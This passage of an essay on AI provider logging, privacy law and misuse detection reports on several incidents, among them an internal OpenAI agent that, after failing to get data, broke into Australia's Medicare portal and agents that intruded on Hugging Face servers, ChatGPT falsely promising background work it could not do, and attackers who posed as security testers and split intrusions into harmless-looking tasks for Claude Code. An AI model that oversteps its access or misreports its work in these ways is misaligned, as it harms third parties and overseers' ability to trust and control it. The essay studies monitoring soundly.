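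The rule also doesn't prevent a false discount, in which the company raises its standard price to $25 and then takes $5 off for logging, because the difference is still $5.

The rule also does not account for how much the translator values her privacy, because it is based on what the data is worth to the company. It allows the largest price differences where companies profit most from people's data, which may be where people have most reason to refuse.

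Safety logs are hard to value this way. A company might know roughly what it saves by training on prompts, but it would struggle to put a monthly value on one customer's contribution to catching fraud. If it can't make a good-faith estimate, it can't charge people for avoiding those logs. That is sensible, because people committing fraud could otherwise pay to avoid monitoring. The law is less clear if the company requires logs from everyone and doesn't let customers pay more to avoid them. The definition of a service difference includes denying service to a consumer, so California could still ask the company to justify turning away people who refuse.

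Some states do not require this calculation. Virginia's privacy law, for example, lets a company charge people who opt out of certain uses of their data a different price without estimating what the data is worth.

California's incentive rule largely doesn't cover OpenAI's free tokens for shared API traffic, because OpenAI gives them to organisations rather than to the people who write the prompts. But the CCPA defines a sale as an exchange of personal data for money or anything else of value. If a homework-help company large enough to be covered by the CCPA gives OpenAI students' questions in return for tokens, this could be a sale. Students could then opt out, and the company would need advance permission for any student it knew to be under 16. For students under 13, a parent would have to give that permission.

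OpenAI could reply that it is only the company's *service provider*, which handles data on the company's behalf. California lets a service provider use a client's data to improve its own services. In the regulations' example, an email marketing firm studies how people respond to one client's messages and then offers the improved service to everyone. Training a general model on children's homework questions is a much broader use, and it is uncertain whether this exception covers it.

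Service providers can also use client data to detect security incidents and malicious or illegal activity, even if the contract doesn't mention this use. An AI provider that briefly keeps prompts to find attacks therefore has a clearer legal position in California than in Europe, though it must still show that keeping them is necessary and proportionate.

### Sensitive data and employees

State rules are stricter for sensitive data, but they often allow safety monitoring. Californians can tell a company to limit its use of sensitive information, such as their health, precise location or religion. This right doesn't apply when the company reasonably needs the data to investigate security incidents, resist fraud or protect someone's physical safety. It also doesn't apply to checking a product's quality or safety, or to improving it. As in the General Motors order, the safety exception therefore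 also covers ordinary product development.

Virginia, Colorado and Connecticut generally require consent before a company processes sensitive data. Washington's My Health My Data Act requires consent to collect health data beyond what a company needs to provide what the person requested, with some exceptions such as detecting fraud. A chatbot can answer a question about two medicines without asking for consent, but the company would probably need separate consent to train on the question. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects a *voiceprint*, a pattern that identifies someone by voice.

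Federal law gives employers wide freedom to monitor the accounts and devices they provide. New York requires them to tell new employees in writing about email and internet monitoring and to obtain an acknowledgement, but acknowledging the notice doesn't give an employee any power to refuse the monitoring.

California gives employees more protection. They have the same rights over their data as customers do, and employers can't retaliate against them for using those rights. Employees can limit how an employer uses their sensitive data, but the employer can still scan outgoing emails to prevent leaks of sensitive personal information. This exception doesn't cover scans for other purposes. The same reasoning should apply to AI transcripts, so in California too an employer could justify using them to investigate a leak more easily than to decide a promotion.

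### When an AI service counts as an eavesdropper

Only public authorities can enforce most of California's consumer privacy law, but individuals can sue over wiretapping. Wiretap law also protects people who speak to an AI service without having accepted its terms.

The federal Wiretap Act normally allows a conversation to be recorded if one party consents, unless the purpose of the recording is to commit a crime or another wrongful act. This makes it hard for customers to sue over calls with a business that agreed to the recording. Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Key ECPA decision outlines important exceptions to the Wiretap Act* describes a case in which a dental patient sued Heartland Dental and its phone provider, RingCentral, over AI tools that recorded, transcribed and analysed calls. Heartland was a party to the patient's calls, so it could in principle give the necessary consent.

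The California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) requires consent from everyone on a confidential call before anyone records it, and forbids outsiders to intercept calls. People can claim at least $5,000 per violation without proving a loss, according to Privacy World (2025). A business that unlawfully recorded 1,000 calls could owe $5 million.

A party to a call can't be liable for intercepting it, and much of the litigation is therefore about whether an AI vendor counts as part of the business that hired it. Under the *extension test*, a vendor that only records and analyses calls for its client is treated as the client's tool, like a tape recorder, but a vendor that uses the calls for its own purposes is an outsider. Under the *capability test*, a vendor is an outsider if it could use the calls for its own purposes, whether or not it does.

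Federal courts in California have recently favoured the capability test. In February 2025 a judge refused to dismiss claims over Google's AI software for call centres. Goodwin (2025) reports that the judge rejected Google's arguments that it only supplied a tool and didn't train its model on the data.

In August 2025 Judge Susan Illston adopted the capability test in *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, according to Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025). Taylor had phoned Domino's to order a pizza and thought she was speaking to an employee. She hadn't agreed to speak to ConverseNow, the vendor Domino's had chosen. She alleged that ConverseNow's AI system had taken the call and recorded her name, address and card details, and that the company used such recordings to improve its services (Wilson Sonsini, 2025).

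That November another court allowed claims against Invoca, whose software turns customer calls into searchable transcripts and reports. The court acknowledged the disagreement over the two tests but refused to treat Invoca as an extension of the business that received the call (Holland & Knight, 2026).

The most important recent ruling concerns Otter.ai, which transcribes online meetings. A participant can bring Otter's notetaker into a meeting with people who have never used the service. In August 2026 Judge Eumi Lee let claims over real-time interception, eavesdropping and biometric voice data proceed. She dismissed claims of unauthorised computer access and found that several plaintiffs hadn't adequately shown a reasonable expectation of privacy, according to Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026). Baird Holm's *Core Privacy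 Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) adds that the federal wiretap claim survived.

None of these courts found that a company had broken the law. At this stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they could support a claim. But the rulings give businesses a reason to look closely at what their AI vendors receive in return for a low price. Accepting a discount in exchange for letting a vendor train on customers' calls makes the vendor look more like an outsider under either test. A contract that forbids the vendor to use the calls, and a system that prevents it from doing so, would make it harder to argue that the vendor is an outsider.

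People who type directly into ChatGPT have a weaker case against OpenAI, because OpenAI is the party they are writing to. They may have a stronger case against an advertising company whose tracker receives their prompts. *AI changes the conversation around California's wiretap law* (Dinzeo, 2026) suggests that the Otter ruling offers clues about pending claims over ChatGPT and Grok.

Some companies have also won. A judge dismissed a suit claiming that Google used Gemini to track private emails, chats and video calls. The plaintiffs hadn't been specific enough about what data Google accessed, though they could try again (Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now*). A user lost a proposed class action against Meta over voiceprints because he had agreed to Meta's use of his personal data when he opened his account (Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action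 Over 'Voiceprints'*).

Under the Meta ruling, an ordinary sign-up can defeat a lawsuit even though it wouldn't satisfy the consent requirements in California's privacy regulations. It also gives a company little protection against claims by people like Taylor, who never had an account.

Bleicher and Landis (2026) report continuing suits over voice agents, notetakers and built-in assistants in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*. In July 2026 California's legislature was considering a bill to reduce this litigation, according to Law360's *Data Privacy & AI Issues To Watch For The Rest Of 2026* (2026).

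### The order to keep deleted chats

A company that follows its own privacy promises can still be required to keep data that a user told it to delete. This happened to OpenAI after *The New York Times* and other news organisations sued it for copyright infringement and sought ChatGPT's records as evidence that the chatbot had reproduced their work.

In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise chats that users wanted deleted. She wasn't satisfied with its answers. On 13 May she ordered the company to keep all "output log data" that it would otherwise delete, whether at a user's request or because a privacy law required it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

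OpenAI objected, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it reasonable to infer that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. That may well be true of some users, but the order also covered anyone who had deleted a question about an illness.

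Lightcap (2025) said in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* that the order affected ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, as well as API customers without zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI stored the data separately, and only a small legal and security team could access it. The order didn't affect customers using ZDR because OpenAI never stored their prompts and responses. OpenAI did store Enterprise customers' data, but the court clarified that the order excluded it.

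OpenAI's obligation to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months. The news organisations and OpenAI had agreed to this, and the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) confirmed it on 9 October. OpenAI still had to keep most of the data it had already preserved, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving data from accounts linked to dozens of websites that the news organisations had named.

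Preserving chats is different from giving them to the other side. OpenAI had to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations, but these came from records it had kept in the ordinary course of business. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) says the company selected them at random from consumer chats between December 2022 and November 2024 and removed identifying details. OpenAI had offered to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations, but Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample.

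Stein upheld that decision on 5 January 2026. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that he relied on the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting use of the data. He also distinguished the chats from the secretly recorded phone calls in an earlier case, because ChatGPT users had given OpenAI their data voluntarily.

A user who accepted OpenAI's terms to get help with a letter had not agreed to let a newspaper's lawyers read it. An unfortunate consequence of bundled consent is that the privacy argument against letting the lawyers read it was weaker because she had given the letter to OpenAI voluntarily. In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

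Lawsuits can also discourage a company from deleting data, because an accusation of improper deletion may lead it to keep too much. In July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting chat logs and concealing its ability to search for their work (Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*).

People who agree to retention for safety or training therefore accept the risk that a court will order the company to hand over their logs. Promises not to train on a log, or to let only a few safety reviewers read it, don't bind a court. Shorter retention reduces the risk, since a company can't hand over what it no longer has. A Claude user who allows training may leave up to five years of de-identified chats open to such an order, compared with about 30 days of chats if she refuses. Storing logs in a customer's own cloud account, as Anthropic's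 Enterprise Frontier Safeguards does, shifts the risk to the customer. A bank's opponents in court could then ask the bank for its employees' prompts, including those it kept only so that Anthropic's software could check them for misuse.

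## How logs are turned into safety findings

Providers ask users to accept these legal risks partly to find attacks and faults. A person or program must examine the stored logs to detect these problems, and safety improves only if someone acts on the results.

### From one request to a ban

Suppose a man is using an AI coding agent to break into companies' networks. He splits the work into small tasks. In one, he asks the agent to check whether some login details work on a server, a request that system administrators also make every day.

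The provider has to process this request anyway, so at the *capture* stage it only decides what to record. If it keeps the agent's reply but not its actions, a reviewer will see only the agent's summary of its work. If it doesn't record which account sent the request, nobody can connect it with the man's other requests. The log also leaves out users the provider doesn't monitor, which limits every later stage.

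A classifier then scores the request, usually as it arrives. Without real-time scoring, a provider can't stop an agent before it acts, which is why Anthropic runs real-time classifiers even for customers with zero data retention (ZDR). But OpenAI admits in *Helping people when they need it most* that some content it should have blocked got through, usually because its classifier underestimated the content's severity. A classifier would probably let the man's request through too, which would be the right decision for most people who send such a request.

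A provider has to keep a request if it wants to judge it later alongside others. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), for example, Anthropic analyses a rolling window of traffic in the customer's own storage. Retention also lets a provider search old records with a better detector, which is useful when it learns about a new kind of attack after it has been used.

Next, a program compares the stored requests. It might find that one account has tried login details on 40 servers belonging to 12 unrelated companies. Without this comparison, the attempts would look to the provider like 40 routine tasks. OpenAI told Axios that it often sees this kind of risk with more capable models.

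Someone still has to find out whether the man is a criminal or a security tester whose clients hired him to do this. Anthropic thinks human reviewers remain useful even as automated review improves, because they can confirm real misuse and dismiss false alarms. A provider that skips human review must either ban people because a program flagged them or ignore many of the flags.

In the last stage, the provider can ban the man, warn the companies, call the police or improve its classifier. These actions require different parts of the log. A ban requires only the account, but a warning requires the victims' names, which may appear only in the text. To improve the classifier, engineers need examples of what it missed.

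Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't use EFS data to train classifiers. This gives customers more privacy, and their security teams can still stop an attack, but Anthropic learns less from it that might help protect other customers.

### Why false alarms can outnumber real ones

Most users are innocent, so even a very accurate detector can produce a lot of false alarms. The numbers below are illustrative.

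Suppose a provider monitors 1,000,000 users, of whom 1,000 misuse the service. Its detector catches 90% of the misusers, a share known as its *recall*, and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag 900 misusers, miss the other 100, and flag 999 of the 999,000 innocent users. Its *precision*, the share of flags that are correct, is 900 out of 1,899, or about 47%.

The same detector does much worse at finding rarer problems.

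| Misusers per million users | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 100 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the search for rare unsafe conversations to medical screening. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI says it must tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations.

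A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If reviewers look at all 1,899 flags, confirm 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirm 1% of the false alarms, 810 misusers and about 10 innocent people remain flagged. About 99% of the remaining flags are then correct. However, the provider misses 190 misusers instead of 100, and its reviewers read the records of 999 innocent people. At ten minutes per flag, the review takes about 316 hours, or eight working weeks for one person.

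How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what the provider does in response to them. An innocent programmer may never know that someone briefly checked her requests, but she could lose a client if the provider bans her by mistake. A provider can therefore reasonably set a low threshold for reviewing requests and a much higher one for banning a user.

False alarms also distort estimates of how common a problem is. A provider that simply counted its flags would report 1,899 misusers per million, nearly twice the real number. It can correct for this if it knows how often its detector errs:

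true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (0.1899% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%), or 0.1%, the true rate. But if the provider believed that its false-alarm rate was 0.15% instead of 0.1%, an error of one flag per 2,000 innocent users, it would get 0.044%, less than half the true rate.

### Two espionage operations

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic found what is now the best-known attack that a provider has discovered in its logs. According to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code to attack roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a handful of them. Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved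 the most important steps.

The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software divided each attack into tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Their sustained activity eventually led to their detection. Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations where appropriate. It used Claude to help analyse the data. Afterwards it improved its classifiers and started work on systems to detect such attacks earlier.

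This is good evidence for cross-request detection, because the individual tasks had seemed harmless, but much weaker evidence for any particular retention period. Anthropic doesn't say how long the operation had been running when the company noticed it, so readers can't tell whether ten days of logs would have been enough. The group was also conspicuous, and a more patient one might have been harder to detect.

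Outsiders could not check even basic facts about the attack, because only Anthropic had the logs. In a shorter account under the same title, the company first wrote that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. The next day it corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second, which is a much lower rate.

In September 2026, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One of these operations targeted roughly 50 organisations. Its operators were Chinese speakers, two of them undergraduates. They took students' personal data from an education-technology company, got into a retailer's production systems, and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Some of their agents kept running while the operators were away. Anthropic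 banned the accounts and added monitoring for related activity.

These operators didn't use Anthropic's strongest models. Anthropic found only one case in the report that involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, in which someone tried to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its outputs. The June 2026 retention rule applied only to covered models, so Anthropic found the operation against 50 organisations without it. The case is therefore better evidence for ordinary retention than for taking ZDR away from banks.

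Anthropic could reply that criminals also work from inside its customers' accounts. Some of the attackers in the report stole the keys that companies' software uses to access Claude. One group used a stolen key for about three weeks, and a political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, mixing his requests with those of the real customers. If one of those customers had ZDR, Anthropic would have had no stored requests to compare. These thefts are a better argument for monitoring businesses than the espionage cases, and such monitoring is also in the customers' interest.

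Anthropic credits its safeguards for the lack of malicious activity on Fable and Mythos. That may be right, but Fable had been on sale for less than three of the nine months the report covers, and Anthropic can only report misuse it noticed.

### The attacks that nobody counted

Anthropic chose these cases because they were its most notable and novel, and it says they aren't typical, so readers can't use them to estimate how much misuse there is or what share of it Anthropic catches. A provider that publishes ten cases may have caught ten attacks out of 11 or ten out of 1,000. Anthropic also sees only how Claude is used, so it can't follow an attacker who moves to another company's model.

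A provider could estimate how much misuse its detector misses by having people read a random sample of unflagged conversations. This is the most direct way to measure how well monitoring works, but it is extremely intrusive. In the earlier example, the 100 missed misusers are among 998,101 unflagged users, or about one in 10,000. To find ten of them, reviewers would have to examine the records of about 100,000 people, nearly all of them innocent.

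Providers have less intrusive options. They can run simulated attacks through their own systems and count how many their detectors catch, although this covers only the attacks the testers thought of. They could also publish how many incidents they first heard about from victims, police or other companies. If most reports came from outside, users would have reason to doubt that their logs provided much protection.

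### Users in distress

Monitoring can also show how many users are in distress and whether a model responds to them well. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some users may be in both groups.

OpenAI calls these initial estimates and warns that they may change materially as its methods improve. It doesn't publish the false-alarm rate for them. If the rate were 0.1%, as in the example above, and OpenAI hadn't corrected for it, about two-thirds of the 0.15% could be false alarms. The estimate could also be too low, since some people in danger never say so explicitly. The figures show that a large chatbot company has to deal with this problem every day, but they don't establish how common suicidal planning is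 among its users.

OpenAI also used real conversations to measure the effect of an update meant to help GPT-5 recognise distress better. It estimated from recent traffic that the updated model gave 65% fewer responses that fell short of OpenAI's standards in conversations about suicide and self-harm. It reported the same reduction for challenging conversations about other mental health problems.

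Tests outside real traffic also showed improvement, by widely varying amounts. On difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, an automated test rated 91% of the new model's responses as compliant, up from 77% for the previous GPT-5. On other mental health conversations, the figure rose from 27% to 92%. Clinicians found that the new model gave 52% fewer undesirable answers than the older GPT-4o about self-harm and suicide, and 39% fewer about other mental health problems.

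The clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time about whether a response was desirable. This disagreement doesn't undermine the finding that the model improved, since all the measurements show improvement. But the 65% figure depends partly on OpenAI's own definition of a good answer, which a sensible psychiatrist might dispute.

Producing figures like these doesn't require tracking individual users, so tools that summarise conversations in bulk, such as Anthropic's Clio, are well suited to it.

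### Faults that nobody had thought to test for

Besides counting conversations about suicide, which it knew to look for, OpenAI has searched for faults that no one had defined in advance. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes the method. OpenAI had AI models look through past ChatGPT conversations for ones in which the user's mood got worse. The models then considered whether ChatGPT had done something wrong that might explain the change, and grouped similar faults together.

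Some of the faults would be hard to anticipate. One user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, but the request could have meant either some cells or entire rows. ChatGPT took it to mean entire rows and didn't suggest a backup, and the user lost all of the data. Another user waited for hours because ChatGPT kept promising to finish work in the background, which it couldn't do.

Conversations in which the user's mood got worse were about twice as likely to break OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. If one in 100 conversations normally broke the rules, about one in 50 of these would, and the judges would still have to dismiss the other 49. Newer models were better than older ones at dismissing such conversations in OpenAI's tests. But the test set deliberately contained a larger share of bad behaviour than real traffic, so a judge will produce more false alarms for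 each real fault in actual use.

The method also works best when users react. A woman who gets a wrong but reassuring answer about her mother's medicines may thank the chatbot and leave. Sheahan reports that the judges found some faults that users didn't seem to notice, but in conversations where something else had upset the user. Sycophancy would be especially easy to miss this way because it pleases users.

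The replayed conversations that Williams and colleagues used to predict misbehaviour can also reveal new kinds of misbehaviour before a model's release. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), an automated audit of these conversations would have revealed calculator hacking before users encountered it. Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI found in the ChatGPT traffic it studied.

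OpenAI's predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5, though the worst errors can be about ten times larger. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Even if a fault doesn't appear in *n* random conversations, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 3/*n*, by a standard statistical rule. After a million conversations without the fault, that is three per million, which could affect thousands of people on a service that handles a billion conversations.

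Williams and colleagues also left out conversations with attached files, for technical reasons. The study can't show how often a model misreads an uploaded contract or medical scan, where a mistake could be expensive or dangerous.

WildChat, a set of conversations whose users had agreed to publication, did surprisingly well as a substitute for private logs. When OpenAI replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations, its predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when it used recent ChatGPT traffic. A company that wants to keep everyone's chats for this purpose should have to explain why the extra accuracy justifies keeping them.

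### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five children and a teacher at a local school before taking her own life, the German broadcaster DW reported. About 25 other people were injured.

Eight months before a mass shooting in Canada, OpenAI banned the suspect's ChatGPT account. Its misuse-detection systems had flagged the account in June 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reports that OpenAI considered referring her to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police but decided that her activity didn't meet its threshold for a referral. The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect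 months ago* reports that some employees had raised the alarm about her at the time.

OpenAI had captured the conversations, its detector had worked, and people had reviewed the case. More logs from other users wouldn't have changed the decision. The ban was a weak response to a person who might be dangerous, because it protected OpenAI's service without protecting anyone near her. It also meant OpenAI could no longer see what she wrote on that account.

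Later that February, OpenAI said it would have sent her messages to the police under its recently changed policies, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to Tumbler Ridge in April. Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to alert police* (2026) reports that David Eby, the province's premier, called the apology "grossly insufficient". Eby wants a national threshold for when AI companies must alert the authorities.

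A lower threshold would also have drawbacks. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 1,000 people whom a company bans for violent content would go on to attack someone. If the company referred all of them, police would investigate 999 people who would never attack anyone for each one who would. Many of the 999 would be novelists, angry teenagers or people who needed a doctor. Some people would still think this worthwhile to prevent eight deaths, but police would have to identify the one dangerous person among 1,000 reports, and nobody knows whether they would have done so in this case.

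An advantage of Eby's proposal is that elected politicians would decide how to balance these risks, and users could find out in advance what might get their messages reported to the police. A user who agrees to "safety monitoring" may expect the company to close her account if she breaks the rules, but she may not expect a visit from the police.

### The Medicare breach

OpenAI was also slow to warn the Australian government about an attack by one of its agents. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a government portal. It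 retrieved some non-public files, but the government said the agent had not accessed personal information.

OpenAI's security team reviewed billions of evaluation and training runs and had documented the breach internally by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email the next afternoon. The prime minister's office didn't hear about it until nine days after the email was sent.

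The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government about the breach, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). The report dates the breach to 18 July, but the documents give the date as 19 June, and *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) also places it in June.

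According to the dates in the documents, 83 days passed between the breach and the email. OpenAI took up to 54 of them to find and document what had happened, which is partly excusable given how many records it had to search. The remaining 29 days or more are much harder to excuse, because OpenAI knew about the breach and could have phoned Services Australia, which could then have fixed the vulnerability before someone else found it.

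The case also shows the value of keeping some records longer than 30 days. If OpenAI had deleted the record of this run after a month, a search in August would not have found it. But these were records of OpenAI's own agent, so the company could keep them for years without storing a customer's private conversations.

Similar problems arose in a more serious attack that summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and ran their own code on 41 of its production servers. Axios ran a 2026 report under the headline *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said OpenAI didn't notice the intrusion until well after others had contained it and alerted the FBI.

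OpenAI didn't need customers' consent to monitor its own agents in either case. It could have improved its detection by checking the agents' actions as they happened, and its response by deciding in advance whom to call, without storing any more user conversations.

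## What monitoring by consent leaves unseen

OpenAI could search every run of its own agents, but a provider that asks its users for permission gets records only from those who agree. *Coverage* is the share of relevant use or harm that a provider monitors. A provider can cover most of its users but very little of the misuse, because people who misuse the system have the strongest reason to refuse. The resulting error is a form of *selection bias*, because those who agree to monitoring differ from those who don't.

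The big chatbot companies avoid part of this problem because users can't opt out of the companies' checks for misuse. In a fully voluntary scheme, refusals to be monitored can distort every finding.

### How refusals distort the count

Let p be the true share of users who misuse a service, a the share of misusers who accept monitoring, and b the share of everyone else who accepts it. The provider will then observe this rate of misuse among the people it monitors:

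observed rate = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

The top of the fraction counts monitored misusers, and the bottom counts all monitored users.

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users, of whom 1,000 (0.1%) misuse it. If 10% of the misusers and 60% of the others accept monitoring, the provider monitors 599,500 people, about 60% of its users, but only 100 of the misusers. Even if it recognises every misuser it monitors, it will observe a misuse rate of about 0.017%, a sixth of the true rate.

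A real detector also makes mistakes. The table uses the detector from the earlier example, which catches 90% of the misusers it checks and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

| | Everyone monitored | Monitoring by consent |
|---|---|---|
| Users monitored | 1,000,000 | 599,500 |
| Misusers among them | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 900 | 90 |
| False alarms | 999 | 599 |
| Share of flags that are right | 47% | 13% |

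Asking for consent removes 90% of the correct flags but only 40% of the false alarms. Reviewers then have to read the records of nearly seven innocent people for each misuser they find, compared with about one when the provider monitors everyone.

When misuse is rare, the rate observed among consenting users is roughly the true rate multiplied by the share of misusers who consent and divided by the share of ordinary users who consent. If a provider has one million users and 1,000 of them are misusers, the true rate is 0.1%. If 10% of each group consents, the provider misses 900 misusers but gets the rate right. A more generous benefit can make the estimate worse. If a bigger discount persuades 90% of ordinary users to consent but still only 10% of misusers, the observed rate falls to 0.011%, a ninefold underestimate.

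The provider can't correct its figure by reversing the formula, because it can't tell from its logs what share of misusers joined. Suppose it observes a misuse rate of 0.017% among the users who joined, and knows that they make up about 60% of all users. If 30% of misusers joined, the true rate is about 0.033%. If only 2% joined, the true rate is about 0.5%, 15 times higher.

Refusals also hide patterns that span several accounts. If an attacker spreads the work over five accounts, and each has an independent 60% chance of being monitored, the provider sees the whole attack only about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). It sees at least one of the accounts 99% of the time, but one account may contain only routine requests, like those that made up Anthropic's espionage cases. Treating the accounts as independent also overstates what the provider would see, because someone who opens five accounts for an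 attack will probably refuse monitoring on all of them.

### Why a large group of volunteers can mislead

It's tempting to think that 599,500 people must be enough to measure almost anything. The statistician Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed why this is wrong. For any sample, however people came to be in it, the difference between the sample's average and the population's average is exactly:

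error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much people differ in whatever the researcher is studying. The correlation ρ, which Meng calls the *data defect correlation*, measures how strongly being in the sample is associated with having a high or low value. In a random sample from a population of N people, ρ is typically about 1/√N, so it nearly vanishes when the population is large. When people choose whether to take part, ρ need not shrink in this way.

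Meng used a survey about the 2016 US presidential election to estimate how much a small correlation can reduce accuracy. He put ρ at about −0.005 for support for Donald Trump, meaning Trump's voters were very slightly less likely to report their intention in the survey. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, would be no more accurate than answers from a random sample of about 400.

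The ordinary formula would give a margin of error of about 0.06 percentage points for those 2.3 million answers, but the real error would be about 2.5 points. As Meng points out, more answers would narrow the margin without moving the estimate closer to the truth.

The chatbot provider has a similar problem. Meng's formula for the size of an equally accurate random sample is approximately:

effective sample size = f / (1 − f) × 1/ρ²

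In the example, f is about 0.6 and ρ is about −0.032, so an estimate from the 599,500 volunteers is about as accurate as one from 1,440 people chosen at random. If the service grew to ten million users and the same shares accepted monitoring, the provider would have records from six million people, but its estimate would still be only about as accurate as one from 1,440 people chosen at random.

A random sample of 10,000 users would contain about ten misusers and give a better estimate, typically wrong by 0.03 percentage points, compared with 0.083 for the volunteers. But a sample is random only if the people in it can't refuse, so a provider that wants to know the rate may do better to monitor a few people without asking than many who agree. This would also expose far fewer people, but it wouldn't stop much misuse, because about 990 of the 1,000 misusers would be outside the sample.

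*Unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) explains one reason people find Meng's result hard to believe. A sample containing 99% of a population gives almost no error even if its selection was somewhat biased, so people assume that samples improve steadily as they approach that size. In practice, even a small bias is very hard to overcome with a big sample that falls short of 99%. For rare misuse, even 99% may not be enough. The missing 1% of a million users is 10,000 people, who could include all 1,000 misusers.

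Volunteers' data also can't show how large the correlation is, because the data include only people who took part. Election researchers can work it out afterwards by comparing their estimate with the votes, but a chatbot provider never gets an official count of its misusers to compare with.

### When the provider finds nothing

A provider that has never seen a case of some harm may want to claim that the harm is rare. The usual test is the *rule of three*, which gave the 3/n limit for OpenAI's replayed conversations. If the true rate is p, the chance that n random users include no case is (1 − p)ⁿ. This is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A provider that found no case among 599,500 random users could therefore be fairly confident that the rate was below five per million.

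But if these users are volunteers, the rule applies only to people like them. If those who cause the harm are a sixth as likely to join as other users, as in the example, the limit rises to about 30 per million. If none of them join, the provider has no useful limit. The same is true of a fault that occurs only in work customers refuse to share, such as the analysis of privileged legal documents.

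A large number of conversations can also make a sample look more informative than it is. A provider learns much less about the whole population from a million chats with 10,000 people than from one chat with each of a million people, because the same person tends to ask similar things. If the detector catches only half of the cases, the upper limit on their true rate doubles.

### Drivers who accepted monitoring for a discount

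An AI provider can't easily check how users who consent to monitoring differ from those who don't, but a car insurer can, because customers who refuse monitoring still file claims when they crash. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) used such claims to study a voluntary monitoring programme at a major US insurer, with records of more than a million drivers in 22 states between 2012 and 2016.

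New customers could plug a small device into the car for up to six months. It tracked mileage, night driving, high speed and harsh braking, and beeped when the driver did something that would count against her. Customers got an average of 4.6% off their first premium for joining, then a further discount that depended on how they drove. Only about 10–20% of new customers completed the programme.

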